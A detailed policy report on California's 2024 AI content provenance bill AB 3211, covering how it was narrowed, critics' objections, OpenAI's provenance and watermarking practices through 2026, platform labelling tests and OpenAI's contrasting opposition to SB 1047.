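# OpenAI's support for California's AB 3211 on AI content provenance

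## What AB 3211 would have required, and how it was narrowed

AB 3211 was a 2024 California bill that would have required AI companies to attach information about origin to the images, video and audio their systems produce, and large online platforms to show that information to users. OpenAI publicly supported it in August 2024. The state Assembly had passed the bill 62–0 in May, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill went to the inactive file, which holds bills set aside without a floor vote, on 31 August, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024).

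The bill calls such information provenance data, meaning a record of where a piece of digital content came from and how it has changed since. There are four common ways to convey it, and much of the argument over AB 3211 depended on how they differ.

- Metadata is descriptive information attached to a file, separate from the picture or sound. The date and camera model stored with a photograph are metadata. Anyone can strip it out, and a screenshot leaves it behind.
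- A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing who vouches for some data and whether anyone has altered it. The signer computes the mark with a secret key, and other people check it with a matching public key. If the data has changed, the check fails.
- A watermark is information hidden in the image, sound or video itself, for instance as a faint pattern in the brightness of pixels, which software can read.
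- A digital fingerprint is a value computed from the content and stored somewhere else, usually in a database. The file itself stays as it was. Someone who comes across a copy computes its fingerprint and looks for a match.

### Who wanted the bill, and why

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, an East Bay Democrat, wrote AB 3211. Its sponsor (in Sacramento, the outside group that campaigns for a bill) was the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a project of California Common Cause. Wicks said she wanted to reduce financial scams, sexual images made without consent, disinformation about elections and public health, and the loss of trust in what people see online.

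The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), describes a Hong Kong company that lost $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone except the victim was a deepfake. It also describes calls to between 5,000 and 20,000 people in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) also warns that once people know how easy faking has become, a liar can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, an effect that legal scholars call the liar's dividend.

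The Assembly staff described the bill as a three-step plan: label all generative AI output as fake, label what cameras and microphones record as real, and make platforms display the labels. They saw "no real alternative", because nobody could build a tool that identifies AI content perfectly. The deepfake bill included rules for cameras because, if only AI content is marked, viewers can learn very little from an unmarked picture, which may be genuine or may come from a system whose maker ignored the law.

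### The final text

The Senate last amended the bill on 23 August 2024. The resulting text, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

The heaviest duties fell on AI providers, meaning any organisation or individual that makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system and offers it to the public in California, for money or free. There was no minimum size. The duties applied only where the system could produce content that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to depict" real people, objects, places or events, which presumably lets out a system that can only draw cartoons. A provider within the rule had to apply provenance data to whatever its system produced or significantly modified, and the data had to communicate four things, in this order of priority:

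1. that the content is synthetic;
2. the name of the AI provider;
3. the time and date at which the provider applied the data, if the technique allows it;
4. which portions of the content are synthetic, if that is relevant and the technique allows it.

The ranking matters because a watermark can hold only a little information. Assembly staff gave the example of a text watermark that consists of using the word "banana" ten times. Nobody would notice it in a document of tens of thousands of words, but in a 100-word snippet, one word in ten would be "banana". A small image also has little room for a watermark, so the provider has to know which information to drop first.

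Press headlines called AB 3211 a watermarking bill, which was accurate for most of its history, but in the final text a watermark was only one option. A provider could instead attach metadata, with or without a digital signature, or use a fingerprint to link the content to metadata stored elsewhere. Whichever method it chose, the provenance data had to be "difficult to remove or disassociate", taking into account the data's accuracy, the quality of the content and widely accepted industry standards. Metadata alone might not have met that requirement, since a screenshot doesn't preserve it, but the best-known industry standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), is itself a standard for signed metadata.

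Providers would also have had to give the public a detection tool, either their own or a third party's. As far as technically feasible, the tool would let users upload a file or paste a link, then show them any provenance data it found and whether and how AI had made or altered the content. A provider could restrict access to the decoder to protect its technique. Assembly staff had identified a good reason for this exception in April. With unlimited access to a decoder, a forger can alter a marked image slightly, test it, and repeat until the decoder no longer detects the mark.

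Before releasing a new marking method to a general audience, the provider had to try to break it, following guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The tests had to cover how well the provenance data survives and whether someone could use the AI system to put false provenance data on content from elsewhere. The Assembly staff compared the second case to using a copy machine. Someone feeds in a real photograph, and the system returns it unchanged except for a watermark that wrongly marks it as fake. The provider had to send full test reports to the California Department of Technology within 90 days. Accredited academic institutions could ask for a summary, but the provider could refuse if disclosure would weaken its security.

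The rules for everyone else were lighter. Nobody could distribute software whose primary purpose was to strip provenance data from synthetic content in a way likely to deceive consumers. Online repositories that make AI systems available could not offer a system that gave its provider no way to apply provenance data. Makers of recording devices had to give users the option to mark genuine photographs, video and sound with provenance data. The default settings had to leave out personal information such as location, and the device had to show when it was applying the data. For devices manufactured before July 2026, makers had to offer users a software update that did the same, if that was feasible and secure.

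The last group the bill covered was large online platforms, meaning social media, video-sharing, messaging, advertising and search services with at least 2 million monthly users in California. They would have had to label synthetic content with any machine-readable provenance data they detected, and let users click the label to inspect the details. Content with no provenance data, or none that the platform could read by feasible methods, would have been labeled "unknown provenance". This label would have been very common, because the duty covered both real and synthetic content, and an ordinary holiday photograph in 2024 had no provenance data that would count. Platforms would also have had to attach a record to what they published, giving the platform's name and the date and time, and report every year on how they moderated deceptive synthetic content. Music had separate disclosure rules,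 and services that mostly show professionally made films, television or games were exempt.

### How the text changed

Wicks introduced AB 3211 in February 2024 as a placeholder about website privacy policies and added the real text on 21 March. That version would have banned distributing open-source AI systems with removable watermarks and required platforms to disable the accounts of users who posted realistic AI content without disclosing it. The Assembly committee removed both provisions in April. Its staff thought the first would effectively have banned open-source generative AI in California and the second raised serious First Amendment problems.

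A good deal remained. As the bill stood on 10 June, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024) differed from the final text on nearly every important point:

| | 10 June 2024 | 23 August 2024 | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Covered, with images, video and audio | No longer named; images, video and audio only | 22 August |
| Marking | "Imperceptible and maximally indelible" watermark | Provenance data that is "difficult to remove or disassociate", by any of several methods | 22 August; "or disassociate" on 23 August |
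| Database | Searchable online database of fingerprints for every potentially deceptive output | None | 22 August |
| Failures | Report to the state within 96 hours, with warnings to other providers | No deadline for failures; test reports within 90 days | 22 August |
| Chatbots | Constant notice, and the user's consent before each conversation | Nothing | 22 August |
| Platform size | 1 million California users in a year | 2 million a month | 22 August |
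| Start | 1 February 2025 (AI providers), 1 March 2025 (platforms), 1 January 2026 (devices) | 1 July 2026 for all | 24 June |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue, whichever is greater | $100,000 if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise $25,000 | 24 June and 23 August |

The 24 June amendments came from the Senate Judiciary Committee, where Wicks agreed to a later start and lower penalties. Committee staff thought the delay would give the technology time to advance and the legislature a chance to adjust the rules. The main rewrite came on the Senate floor on 22 August, with amendments that Senate analysts wrote "substantially narrowed and restructured the bill". The amendments also replaced an audited annual risk report, which both AI providers and platforms would have had to produce, with the platforms' unaudited report on moderation.

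The amendments reduced the penalties most. The bill originally allowed a penalty of 5% of annual revenue per violation for any firm with more than $20 million in revenue. A firm with $4 billion in revenue could have owed $200 million for one violation, and the Assembly staff calculated that Meta could owe $6.7 billion. The amendments of 24 June cut the maximum to $500,000 for an intentional or grossly negligent violation and $50,000 for any other, and those of 23 August cut the higher cap to $100,000. The final caps still applied to each violation, and the text did not define what counts as a single violation. If each unmarked image counted as one, 2,000 of them could bring the total back to $200 million at the higher cap. The Department of Technology would have had to decide what counted. It was an odd choice of enforcer, since it mainly manages the state government's own computing, and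 it estimated that it would need 14 new positions for the work.

OpenAI first appears as a supporter on the list that Senate staff verified on 25 August, after the rewrite, having been absent from the one they verified on 15 August. Adobe and Digimarc, a company that sells watermarking technology, also first appear on the later list. The lists are a poor guide to when a company decided to support the bill, so they don't show that the rewrite won these companies over. Digimarc's chief executive had vouched for it four months earlier, telling an Assembly committee in *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack* (McCormack, 2024) that the tools the bill needed already existed.

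### The objections, and which of them survived

Most critics were writing about earlier versions, so their arguments need checking against the final text. A coalition of business groups that included TechNet, NetChoice and the California Chamber of Commerce addressed the 18 April text. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, offered in April to support the bill if the Assembly amended it, but opposed it by the time of the Senate hearing on the 10 June version. Dean Ball, then an AI policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, criticised the 24 June version at length in *California's Other Big AI Bill*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He criticised it more briefly in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, where he advised Wicks to shelve the bill and return the following year with something narrower.

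The coalition's main complaint was that the technology was not ready. TechNet's *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024) cited researchers at the University of Maryland who had broken every watermarking method then available and had also planted false watermarks in images. It added that no program could watermark text at all. The claim about text was already out of date by the June hearing, because Google had announced a text watermark in May, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted. McCormack said that such tools had been in wide use for years, though he was selling them. Wicks replied that the bill was a first step and did not demand perfection. She argued that watermarks, testing and disclosure together would make deception harder and riskier, and that standards would improve. The final version of the bill answered part of the complaint by no longer covering text and by measuring difficulty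 against accepted industry standards. The Maryland result still counts against every version, because a determined forger could have removed the mark and the law could only have made that harder.

Some of the coalition's privacy objections were already out of date when the letter went out. TechNet warned that platforms might monitor how users type, or match them to the SIM cards in their phones, to catch undisclosed AI text. It also objected to giving outside researchers access to company data. All of this was in the March text, but the amendments of 18 April, the version named at the top of the letter, had deleted it.

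Ball objected to the word "maximally", asking whether everyone would have to switch if the industry settled on a watermark by July 2026 and someone invented a tougher one in January 2027, regardless of the new one's effect on privacy or usability. The 22 August rewrite largely fixed this by letting providers weigh the quality of the content and accepted standards. A small part of the problem remained in the definition of provenance data, which called for "state-of-the-art techniques based on widely adopted and relevant industry standards", because the newest technique is seldom widely adopted.

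He also predicted that the bill could help deceivers, because a fake with its watermark removed would be labeled authentic on social media. This seems wrong even for the June text, which required platforms to mark content as "unknown provenance" when they could not detect its provenance data. A fake without its watermark would have received that label. To get a better one, the forger would have had to attach false provenance data, which is harder and which the required tests were meant to guard against. His objection holds only in that the fake and the holiday photograph would have carried the same label.

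The coalition had a stronger objection about content made with another company's tools. It argued that a platform can mark what its own AI system produces but cannot reliably recognise the output of someone else's. Until August the bill required platforms to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and label synthetic content, even if somebody had stripped the watermark or the system that made the content had never applied one. The Senate removed this duty on 22 August, leaving platforms to read whatever provenance data they could detect. Senate staff reprinted the old objection in their analysis of the final text, as quoted by CalMatters, but this does not show that the coalition still held it against the new wording. A smaller problem remained, because a watermark is often readable only with its maker's decoder, and the final text allowed AI providers to restrict access to theirs. A platform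 could therefore have labelled an image "unknown provenance" even though it carried a working watermark from another company.

Ball's most serious criticism concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their developers do not see what users generate, so they could not have kept the required database of every potentially deceptive output. The bill would also have barred hosting sites from offering systems that did not apply watermarks. On one reading, Hugging Face, the largest such site, would have had to take down most of its generative models. Ball was unsure of that reading because the bill regulated AI "systems" and never mentioned models. The Senate removed the database requirement and softened the rule for hosting sites, so that a system had to allow its provider to apply provenance data but no longer had to apply a watermark itself.

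In August, the bill still would have required developers of open-weight image models, like OpenAI, to make provenance data difficult to remove, even though anyone who downloads an open-weight model can delete the code that applies it. Someone who substantially modified the model and published the result would also have become a provider with their own duties, but the text did not specify how far the original developer was responsible for what users did in private. The August text also had no exemption for older models. The April text had included one, but it let a system released before the law stay available only if its provider built a decoder that recognised its output with 99 percent accuracy, or proved that the system could not produce anything a person might take for real. Wicks removed that clause in June without replacing it, so a model released in 2022 and since abandoned by its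 developer would have faced the same rules as a new one.

The final bill addressed other complaints from Hyperdimensional. It dropped the consent notice before every chatbot conversation, and it no longer accidentally covered models that generate DNA sequences, because its duties applied only to systems whose output could pass for a depiction of something real. It still did not define "recording device," a term that Ball had pointed out might include a brain scanner.

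Oakland Privacy wanted language that favoured no particular technology, and the August definition of provenance data largely met that request. It also wanted the bill to concentrate on especially harmful content, but Wicks did not make that change. The final text covered all realistic synthetic content, including satire and art. In the spring, the business coalition had predicted that people would stop reading labels if they saw them on everything. The requirement to mark all unlabelled content as "unknown provenance" made that more likely. Oakland Privacy, TechNet and NetChoice were all still listed as opponents on 25 August.

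## How OpenAI labels its own content, and whether that would have met the bill

When OpenAI backed AB 3211 in August 2024, it was already attaching signed provenance metadata to images from DALL-E 3, its image generator at the time. The metadata followed the C2PA standard, one of the methods the final bill allowed. Whether that would have been enough to meet the bill depends on how the standard works and what its metadata can withstand.

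### How C2PA works

C2PA calls a record made to its standard a Content Credential. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated the system with a picture of a fluffy cat on a chair.

1. The software that makes the picture writes down statements about it, which C2PA calls assertions. For the cat, they gave the tool (DALL-E), the date (5 May 2024) and a change of file format. A separate field can record that the source was an AI system.
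2. The software computes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and adds it to the record. If anyone alters the picture even slightly, the same calculation gives a different code. A hash is therefore much stricter than a digital fingerprint, which can also match near copies.
3. The software signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms who owns the key. Web browsers rely on the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's website really belongs to the bank.
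4. A reader opens the picture in software that supports the standard. That software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of authorities that C2PA trusts.

If everything matches, the reader knows who signed the record and that neither the record nor the picture has changed since. A match does not show that the record's statements are true, as C2PA stresses in its guide to the system. When someone edits the picture with a tool that supports the standard, the tool adds a new credential that refers back to the old one. OpenAI illustrated this with a picture of a caterpillar edited to add a Santa hat.

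Problems with the credential usually start when someone posts the file to social media. Platforms resize and compress uploads, which changes the file's data even if the picture looks the same, so the old hash no longer matches. The platform's software may also discard the credential. A platform could sign a new credential that records the resizing, but C2PA (2025) acknowledged in a white paper that platforms without support for the standard routinely remove or corrupt credentials.

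As an optional remedy, the standard lets the signer keep a copy of the credential in an online database and hide a watermark in the picture that contains the copy's identifier. If the picture loses its credential, software can read the watermark and fetch the copy. Software can also find the copy using a fingerprint of the picture, though C2PA recommends that a person check the match because fingerprints are inexact. C2PA calls a credential with such a backup "durable".

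A missing credential doesn't show where a picture came from. Using the standard is voluntary, so many cameras and AI tools never add a credential, and a picture that once had one may have lost it. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and warns against assuming anything. But the World Privacy Forum, in a critical report on the standard, observes that the absence of a credential can itself lower trust in a picture.

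### What OpenAI had in place by August 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI, Google and other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to develop ways of telling users when audio or visual content is AI-generated. That commitment did not cover text. Early in 2024 OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to every image created or edited with DALL-E 3, whether in ChatGPT or through the API, which lets developers build on its models. On 7 May 2024 it joined C2PA's steering committee and promised to add the same metadata to videos from Sora, its video generator, once Sora became widely available.

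The announcement, OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), also introduced an image detection classifier, an AI model that estimates from the picture alone whether DALL-E 3 made it. The classifier can therefore work when the metadata is gone. In OpenAI's internal tests, an early version recognised about 98 percent of DALL-E 3 images. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of images that no AI had made, but 5 to 10 percent of images from other AI models.

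Those results are good for a laboratory test but would cause problems on a social network. Suppose a platform had run the classifier on a million pictures, 10,000 of them from DALL-E 3 and the rest from ordinary cameras. It would have caught about 9,800 of the DALL-E 3 images but, at a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, also flagged 4,950 real photographs, so about a third of the flagged pictures would have been real. OpenAI gave access only to a small group of researchers. Sandhini Agarwal, who led its work on trustworthy AI, said in Platformer's *Inside OpenAI's new plan for fighting deepfakes* that the company wanted to understand the tool much better "before it's let loose in the wild".

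For audio, OpenAI had put a watermark into Voice Engine, a custom-voice model it had released only as a limited preview.

OpenAI also had a watermark for text, which it chose not to release. On 4 August 2024, less than three weeks before the Senate dropped text from AB 3211, it updated its May announcement to explain why. It called the method highly accurate, even after local edits, but said that changes to the whole text, such as translation, made it much less reliable. It also worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help write in a second language. Even a low rate of false positives would mean that many writers were wrongly accused. OpenAI considered images, audio and video riskier, and had dealt with them first.

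The complaint about reliability can't have been decisive by itself, because OpenAI was already adding metadata to images, and a screenshot removes it. The risk of false accusations is a clearer difference between image metadata and text watermarks. Image metadata can go missing, but a valid OpenAI signature is very hard to fake, so the metadata will rarely implicate a photographer who didn't use AI. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that some human writing will match by chance.

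### What it does now

In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), published on 19 May, OpenAI conceded that metadata "is not foolproof" and announced that images from ChatGPT, the API and Codex, its coding agent, would also carry SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. The watermark holds less detail than the metadata but is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI also opened a website where anyone can upload an image and check it for both signals. On 31 July it added SynthID to audio and extended the checker to audio files.

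Visible marks are a different matter. A user who wants one on an image has to ask for it in the prompt.

The checker looks only for OpenAI's own signals, and its result is inconclusive when it finds none. According to OpenAI's help page as of November 2026, a positive result means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file, but a signal by itself does not establish whether the tool generated the picture or only edited it.

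OpenAI launched Sora as an app in September 2025. Its videos carried C2PA metadata, a visible watermark and an invisible one that only OpenAI could read. The developer version added neither the visible watermark nor the metadata, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that ChatGPT would not generate video either. TechInformed reported that the app and website were due to close on 26 April and the API on 24 September.

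OpenAI eventually released a text watermark because European law required one. In October 2026 it announced textGrain, which marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the European Union, though API customers anywhere can switch it on. textGrain adjusts the odds of each next word. If the model is equally likely to write "big" or "large", the system prepares two altered versions of those odds, perhaps 80–20 and 20–80, which average out to the original 50–50. A secret key determines which version applies, and the model draws its word at random from that one. After a few hundred words, a detector with the same key can identify that the words the key favored appear more often than chance would explain. The watermark is weaker in mathematics and code, where there is often only one sensible next word and so little to adjust.

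The published results support some of OpenAI's doubts from 2024. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95 percent of those twice as long, with a target of 1 percent false positives. Detection fell to 17 percent when a quarter of the words were changed. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule ...* that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, was "gratified" that the European law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

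### Whether platforms show the credentials

These labels help viewers only if platforms pass them on. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 TikTok became the first social media company to agree to label AI content using Content Credentials, so the practice was still new when OpenAI endorsed AB 3211 a few months later.

Platforms' labelling was still patchy more than a year later. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a Sora video, confirmed that it carried a credential naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was "altered or synthetic", in a description that they had to click to see. In a larger test the same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 of them.

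Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that Pinterest detected OpenAI's C2PA metadata but not Google's, although both companies use the same standard.

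### One image, posted twice

AB 3211 was never enforced, so this analysis of how it would have applied to OpenAI relies on the bill's final text and the company's published practice. Suppose the bill had been in force in August 2024, and someone used DALL-E 3 to make a photorealistic picture of a flooded street in Sacramento, then posted it twice on a large online platform, once with its metadata intact and once with the metadata missing.

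For the first copy, the platform would have had to show a label disclosing the provenance data it detected. A user who tapped the label could have learned that the picture was AI-generated, that it came from OpenAI, and when it was made. The bill did not prescribe the wording, so platforms could have used "Made with AI" or something vaguer, as long as the label was legible and users could inspect the details.

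The second copy would have received the label "unknown provenance". The California Legislature's final text would also have required the platform to attach a record containing its own name, the date and time, and the phrase "unknown creation process". A genuine photograph of a flood, taken on an ordinary phone, would have shown viewers the same label. The label would have been accurate in both cases, but it would have done little to help people decide whether to evacuate.

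The first copy could also have become much like the second. The bill banned software whose primary purpose was to strip provenance data deceptively, but it did not expressly require platforms to leave the original credential in the file. A platform could apparently have read the credential, shown the label and then removed the credential by compressing the picture as usual. Anyone who downloaded that version and posted it elsewhere might have passed on the first platform's name and the date, but nothing about OpenAI.

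An image made in late 2026 would have done better, because the SynthID watermark might have remained after the metadata was lost. The platform would have needed a way to read it. OpenAI offers free automated checks, but it limits their use and reserves higher limits for public-interest work such as fact-checking, so a platform that handles millions of uploads would probably need its own arrangement with OpenAI or Google. Without one, it could have argued that reading the watermark was not "technically feasible" and labeled the image as having "unknown provenance".

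### Which duties OpenAI already met

OpenAI's practices compare with the final bill's individual duties unevenly for August 2024 and better for late 2026. The entries are judgments, since the law never took effect.

| Duty on AI providers | OpenAI in August 2024 | OpenAI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark images | Met for DALL-E 3, with metadata | Largely met, with metadata and a watermark |
| Mark audio | Watermark in Voice Engine, a limited preview | Watermark in audio from ChatGPT and the API |
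| Mark video | Sora not yet widely available; metadata promised | No video product |
| Identify content as synthetic, name the provider, give the date | Met for DALL-E 3 | Met where the metadata survives |
| Make the data difficult to remove or disassociate | Doubtful | Probably met for images and audio |
| Offer the public a detection tool | None of its own, but third-party tools could read C2PA metadata | Met |
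| Test the marking methods and report to the state | New | New |

The classifier would not have met the bill's requirement to offer a detection tool, even if OpenAI had opened it to everyone. The bill defined such a tool as one that reads a watermark, metadata or a digital signature, whereas the classifier makes an estimate from the picture itself. The bill would have allowed OpenAI to point users to a third party's tool instead.

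The hardest question is whether metadata alone could count as "difficult to remove or disassociate". There is a reasonable argument that it could. The bill listed metadata among the acceptable methods, so legislators presumably did not mean to rule it out. The bill also measured difficulty partly against widely accepted industry standards, and C2PA is the obvious candidate for such a standard.

The argument that OpenAI's metadata would not have met the bill is stronger. The bill required data that is hard to remove, and a signature only makes metadata hard to forge. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that people could remove the information, though they could not "easily fake or alter" it, and C2PA also says its metadata can be removed. The Senate added the word "disassociate" on 23 August, and it fairly describes a platform separating a credential from its picture. The industry's own standard offers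 durable credentials as a remedy. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, agrees with critics in *Durable Content Credentials* that neither metadata nor a watermark may be enough by itself. On the more natural reading of the bill, metadata would have qualified only if a watermark or fingerprint backed it up, and OpenAI's images in August 2024 had metadata alone. The Department of Technology might have been more lenient.

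At any date, OpenAI would have needed to do new work to meet the bill's testing requirements. It had measured how cropping and compression affected its classifier, but the bill called for tests of the marks themselves, including whether someone could use the system to put false provenance data on outside content. The Assembly's staff had worried about this risk, which OpenAI now addresses mostly through careful wording. Its checker reports that a file was "processed" by its tools, which is true of a lightly retouched photograph as well as a complete fabrication. The bill's first priority was to identify synthetic content, and a watermark that doesn't distinguish between these cases would have met it only in part. The metadata can distinguish between them if it is still attached.

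OpenAI would have had until 1 July 2026 to comply. It added the image watermark six weeks before that date and the watermark for audio from ChatGPT and the API 30 days after it. The bigger gap would have been in older models. OpenAI's help page excludes API output from models it plans to retire soon, and names the image models gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, along with Sora 2. AB 3211 had no exemption for models near retirement. Unless OpenAI had marked Sora's API output or shut the service earlier, as the threat of fines might well have led it to do, it would have supplied unmarked video for Sora's last 12 weeks.

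## OpenAI's letter of support and its opposition to SB 1047

On 26 August 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had written to Buffy Wicks in support of AB 3211. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote the letter. Five days before the report, he had signed a letter to State Senator Scott Wiener opposing SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Both bills would have let California regulate part of OpenAI's business, but Kwon said he opposed SB 1047 largely because the state shouldn't do so.

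### What is known of the AB 3211 letter

OpenAI emailed its SB 1047 letter to at least one news outlet, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, and the full text is public. Most of what the public knows about the AB 3211 letter comes from Tong's Reuters story, *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*. According to Tong, who reviewed the letter, OpenAI considers transparency and provenance requirements such as watermarking important for AI-generated content, especially in an election year. In the one sentence Tong quoted, Kwon argues that new tools and standards can show people where online content comes from and keep them from mistaking "photorealistic AI-generated content" for human work. The story also mentions AI content in Indonesia's election, but that seems to be background Tong added, not part of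 Kwon's argument.

The word "photorealistic" matches the bill's scope, since its duties covered only systems whose output could pass for a depiction of something real. The rest of the published wording could apply to almost any labelling law. It doesn't mention platforms, cameras, testing or fines, and it doesn't show which version of the bill Kwon had read or whether he asked for changes.

OpenAI was on the Senate staff's list of supporters by 25 August, two days after the last amendments and four days after Kwon's letter on SB 1047.

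Jackson (2024) soon reported, in *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California’s AI Watermarking Bill*, that Adobe and Microsoft had sent similar letters, which the news site TechCrunch had seen. The floor analysis from the California Senate (2024) lists OpenAI and Adobe but not Microsoft. Microsoft's letter may have arrived after 25 August or gone only to Wicks, so the omission doesn't disprove the report. But Microsoft's support is documented only in press accounts, while OpenAI's and Adobe's also appears in the official record.

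The main technology lobby groups in Sacramento still opposed the final text. On the day of the Reuters story, TechNet (2024) wrote to Wicks on behalf of itself, the California Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The groups thanked her for the August amendments but still thought it unrealistic to make platforms label everything users post. They conceded that this "may be close to technically feasible" for images. They added that only a handful of recording devices could attach provenance data, and that companies needed a right to redact their test reports before giving them to the state. They also wanted California to wait for federal standards. Kwon had just made a similar argument to Wiener about SB 1047.

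### Whether OpenAI first opposed the bill

ETCentric's *Bill Mandating GenAI Watermarks Gains Support in California* (2024) reported that OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft had initially opposed AB 3211, calling it "unworkable" and "overly burdensome", but this appears to be a mistake, at least about OpenAI.

The word "unworkable" comes from a letter by BSA (the Software Alliance), a trade group for business software companies. The letter is dated 9 April and addressed to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee (BSA, 2024). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*, one of the group's complaints was that AI providers would have too little time to notify others when a watermark failed. BSA accepted watermarks as one part of transparency. According to LegiScan's *CA AB3211*, Wicks later extended a notification deadline of this kind from 24 hours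 to 96. The August rewrite removed the deadline.

BSA (2024) announced OpenAI as a new member on 3 July, almost three months after the group's April letter, so the letter probably wasn't written on OpenAI's behalf. ITPro could give the opposite impression, because it names OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe as BSA members just before it describes the letter. In June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed neither BSA nor any of the three companies as a supporter or opponent. Adobe and Microsoft may be more closely connected to the letter if they already belonged to BSA in April, but a trade group's position doesn't show what each member thinks.

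### SB 1047 and Kwon's case against it

SB 1047 covered developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to test whether a model could cause critical harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and then reduce any serious risk they found. They would also have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely, and a yearly outside audit of their compliance, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). They would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. Earlier in August, Wiener had weakened the bill's enforcement, partly at the request of Anthropic, a rival AI developer, so that the state could seek penalties only once harm had occurred or was imminent. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created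 a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

Kwon agreed with the bill's aim of safe development. His first objection in the letter from OpenAI (2024) was that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. He argued that the federal government has the specialists for these risks in bodies such as the National Security Council and the new US AI Safety Institute. SB 1047 would instead have relied on the state attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models. Kwon warned that if states compete with the federal government for the few people who understand the subject, neither will have enough.

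He also objected to "a patchwork of state laws" and argued that one set of federal policies would do more for innovation and for America's lead over countries such as China. His last main argument was that companies and people might leave California. He drew on Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the state, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

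The federal policies that Kwon presented as the alternative required little of developers. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the voluntary commitments OpenAI had made to the White House, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said one bill gave the AI Safety Institute Congress's backing, another widened access to computing and other research resources, and the third was about AI education. By that description, none of the bills would have required a company to test a model before releasing it.

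Near the end of the letter, Kwon wrote that states could usefully write targeted policies on "potential bias in hiring" and deepfakes, and help to build data centres and power plants. OpenAI was ready to work with California legislators on laws of that kind.

Wiener replied the same week that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, since Kwon objected to the state agencies that would enforce the rules but hardly to the rules themselves. Wiener also claimed that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill's core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", but Kwon had written only that OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions".

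Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He added that, by the same logic, California would never have passed its data privacy law and its residents would have had no protection. He called the threat that companies would leave California a "tired argument", because SB 1047 applied to anyone who offered services to Californians, wherever the company had its headquarters. That answers the worry that companies would incorporate in another state. It answers Lofgren's second worry less well, because a company could have avoided the bill by withholding a model from California.

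The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 (Aaronson, *In Support of SB 1047*). The Senate approved the amended bill by 29 to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, but he was glad the governor agreed that California had a role in reducing the risks of AI (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). OpenAI got the outcome it wanted, but it apparently didn't persuade Newsom that the state should leave the issue alone.

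### A line between federal and state matters

OpenAI may have applied one principle to both bills, that the federal government should regulate frontier models (the most capable ones) and states should pass narrower laws on problems such as deepfakes. The best evidence for this is the date of the SB 1047 letter. Kwon named deepfakes as a subject for the states a day before the Senate rewrote AB 3211, and before anyone reported that OpenAI supported that bill, so he didn't invent the distinction afterwards to explain away a contradiction. But he may already have been planning the AB 3211 letter, and no published source shows when OpenAI decided to support the bill.

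His national security argument is a good reason to treat the two bills differently. Judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent takes scarce and partly secret knowledge that isn't needed to check whether an image carries a readable label.

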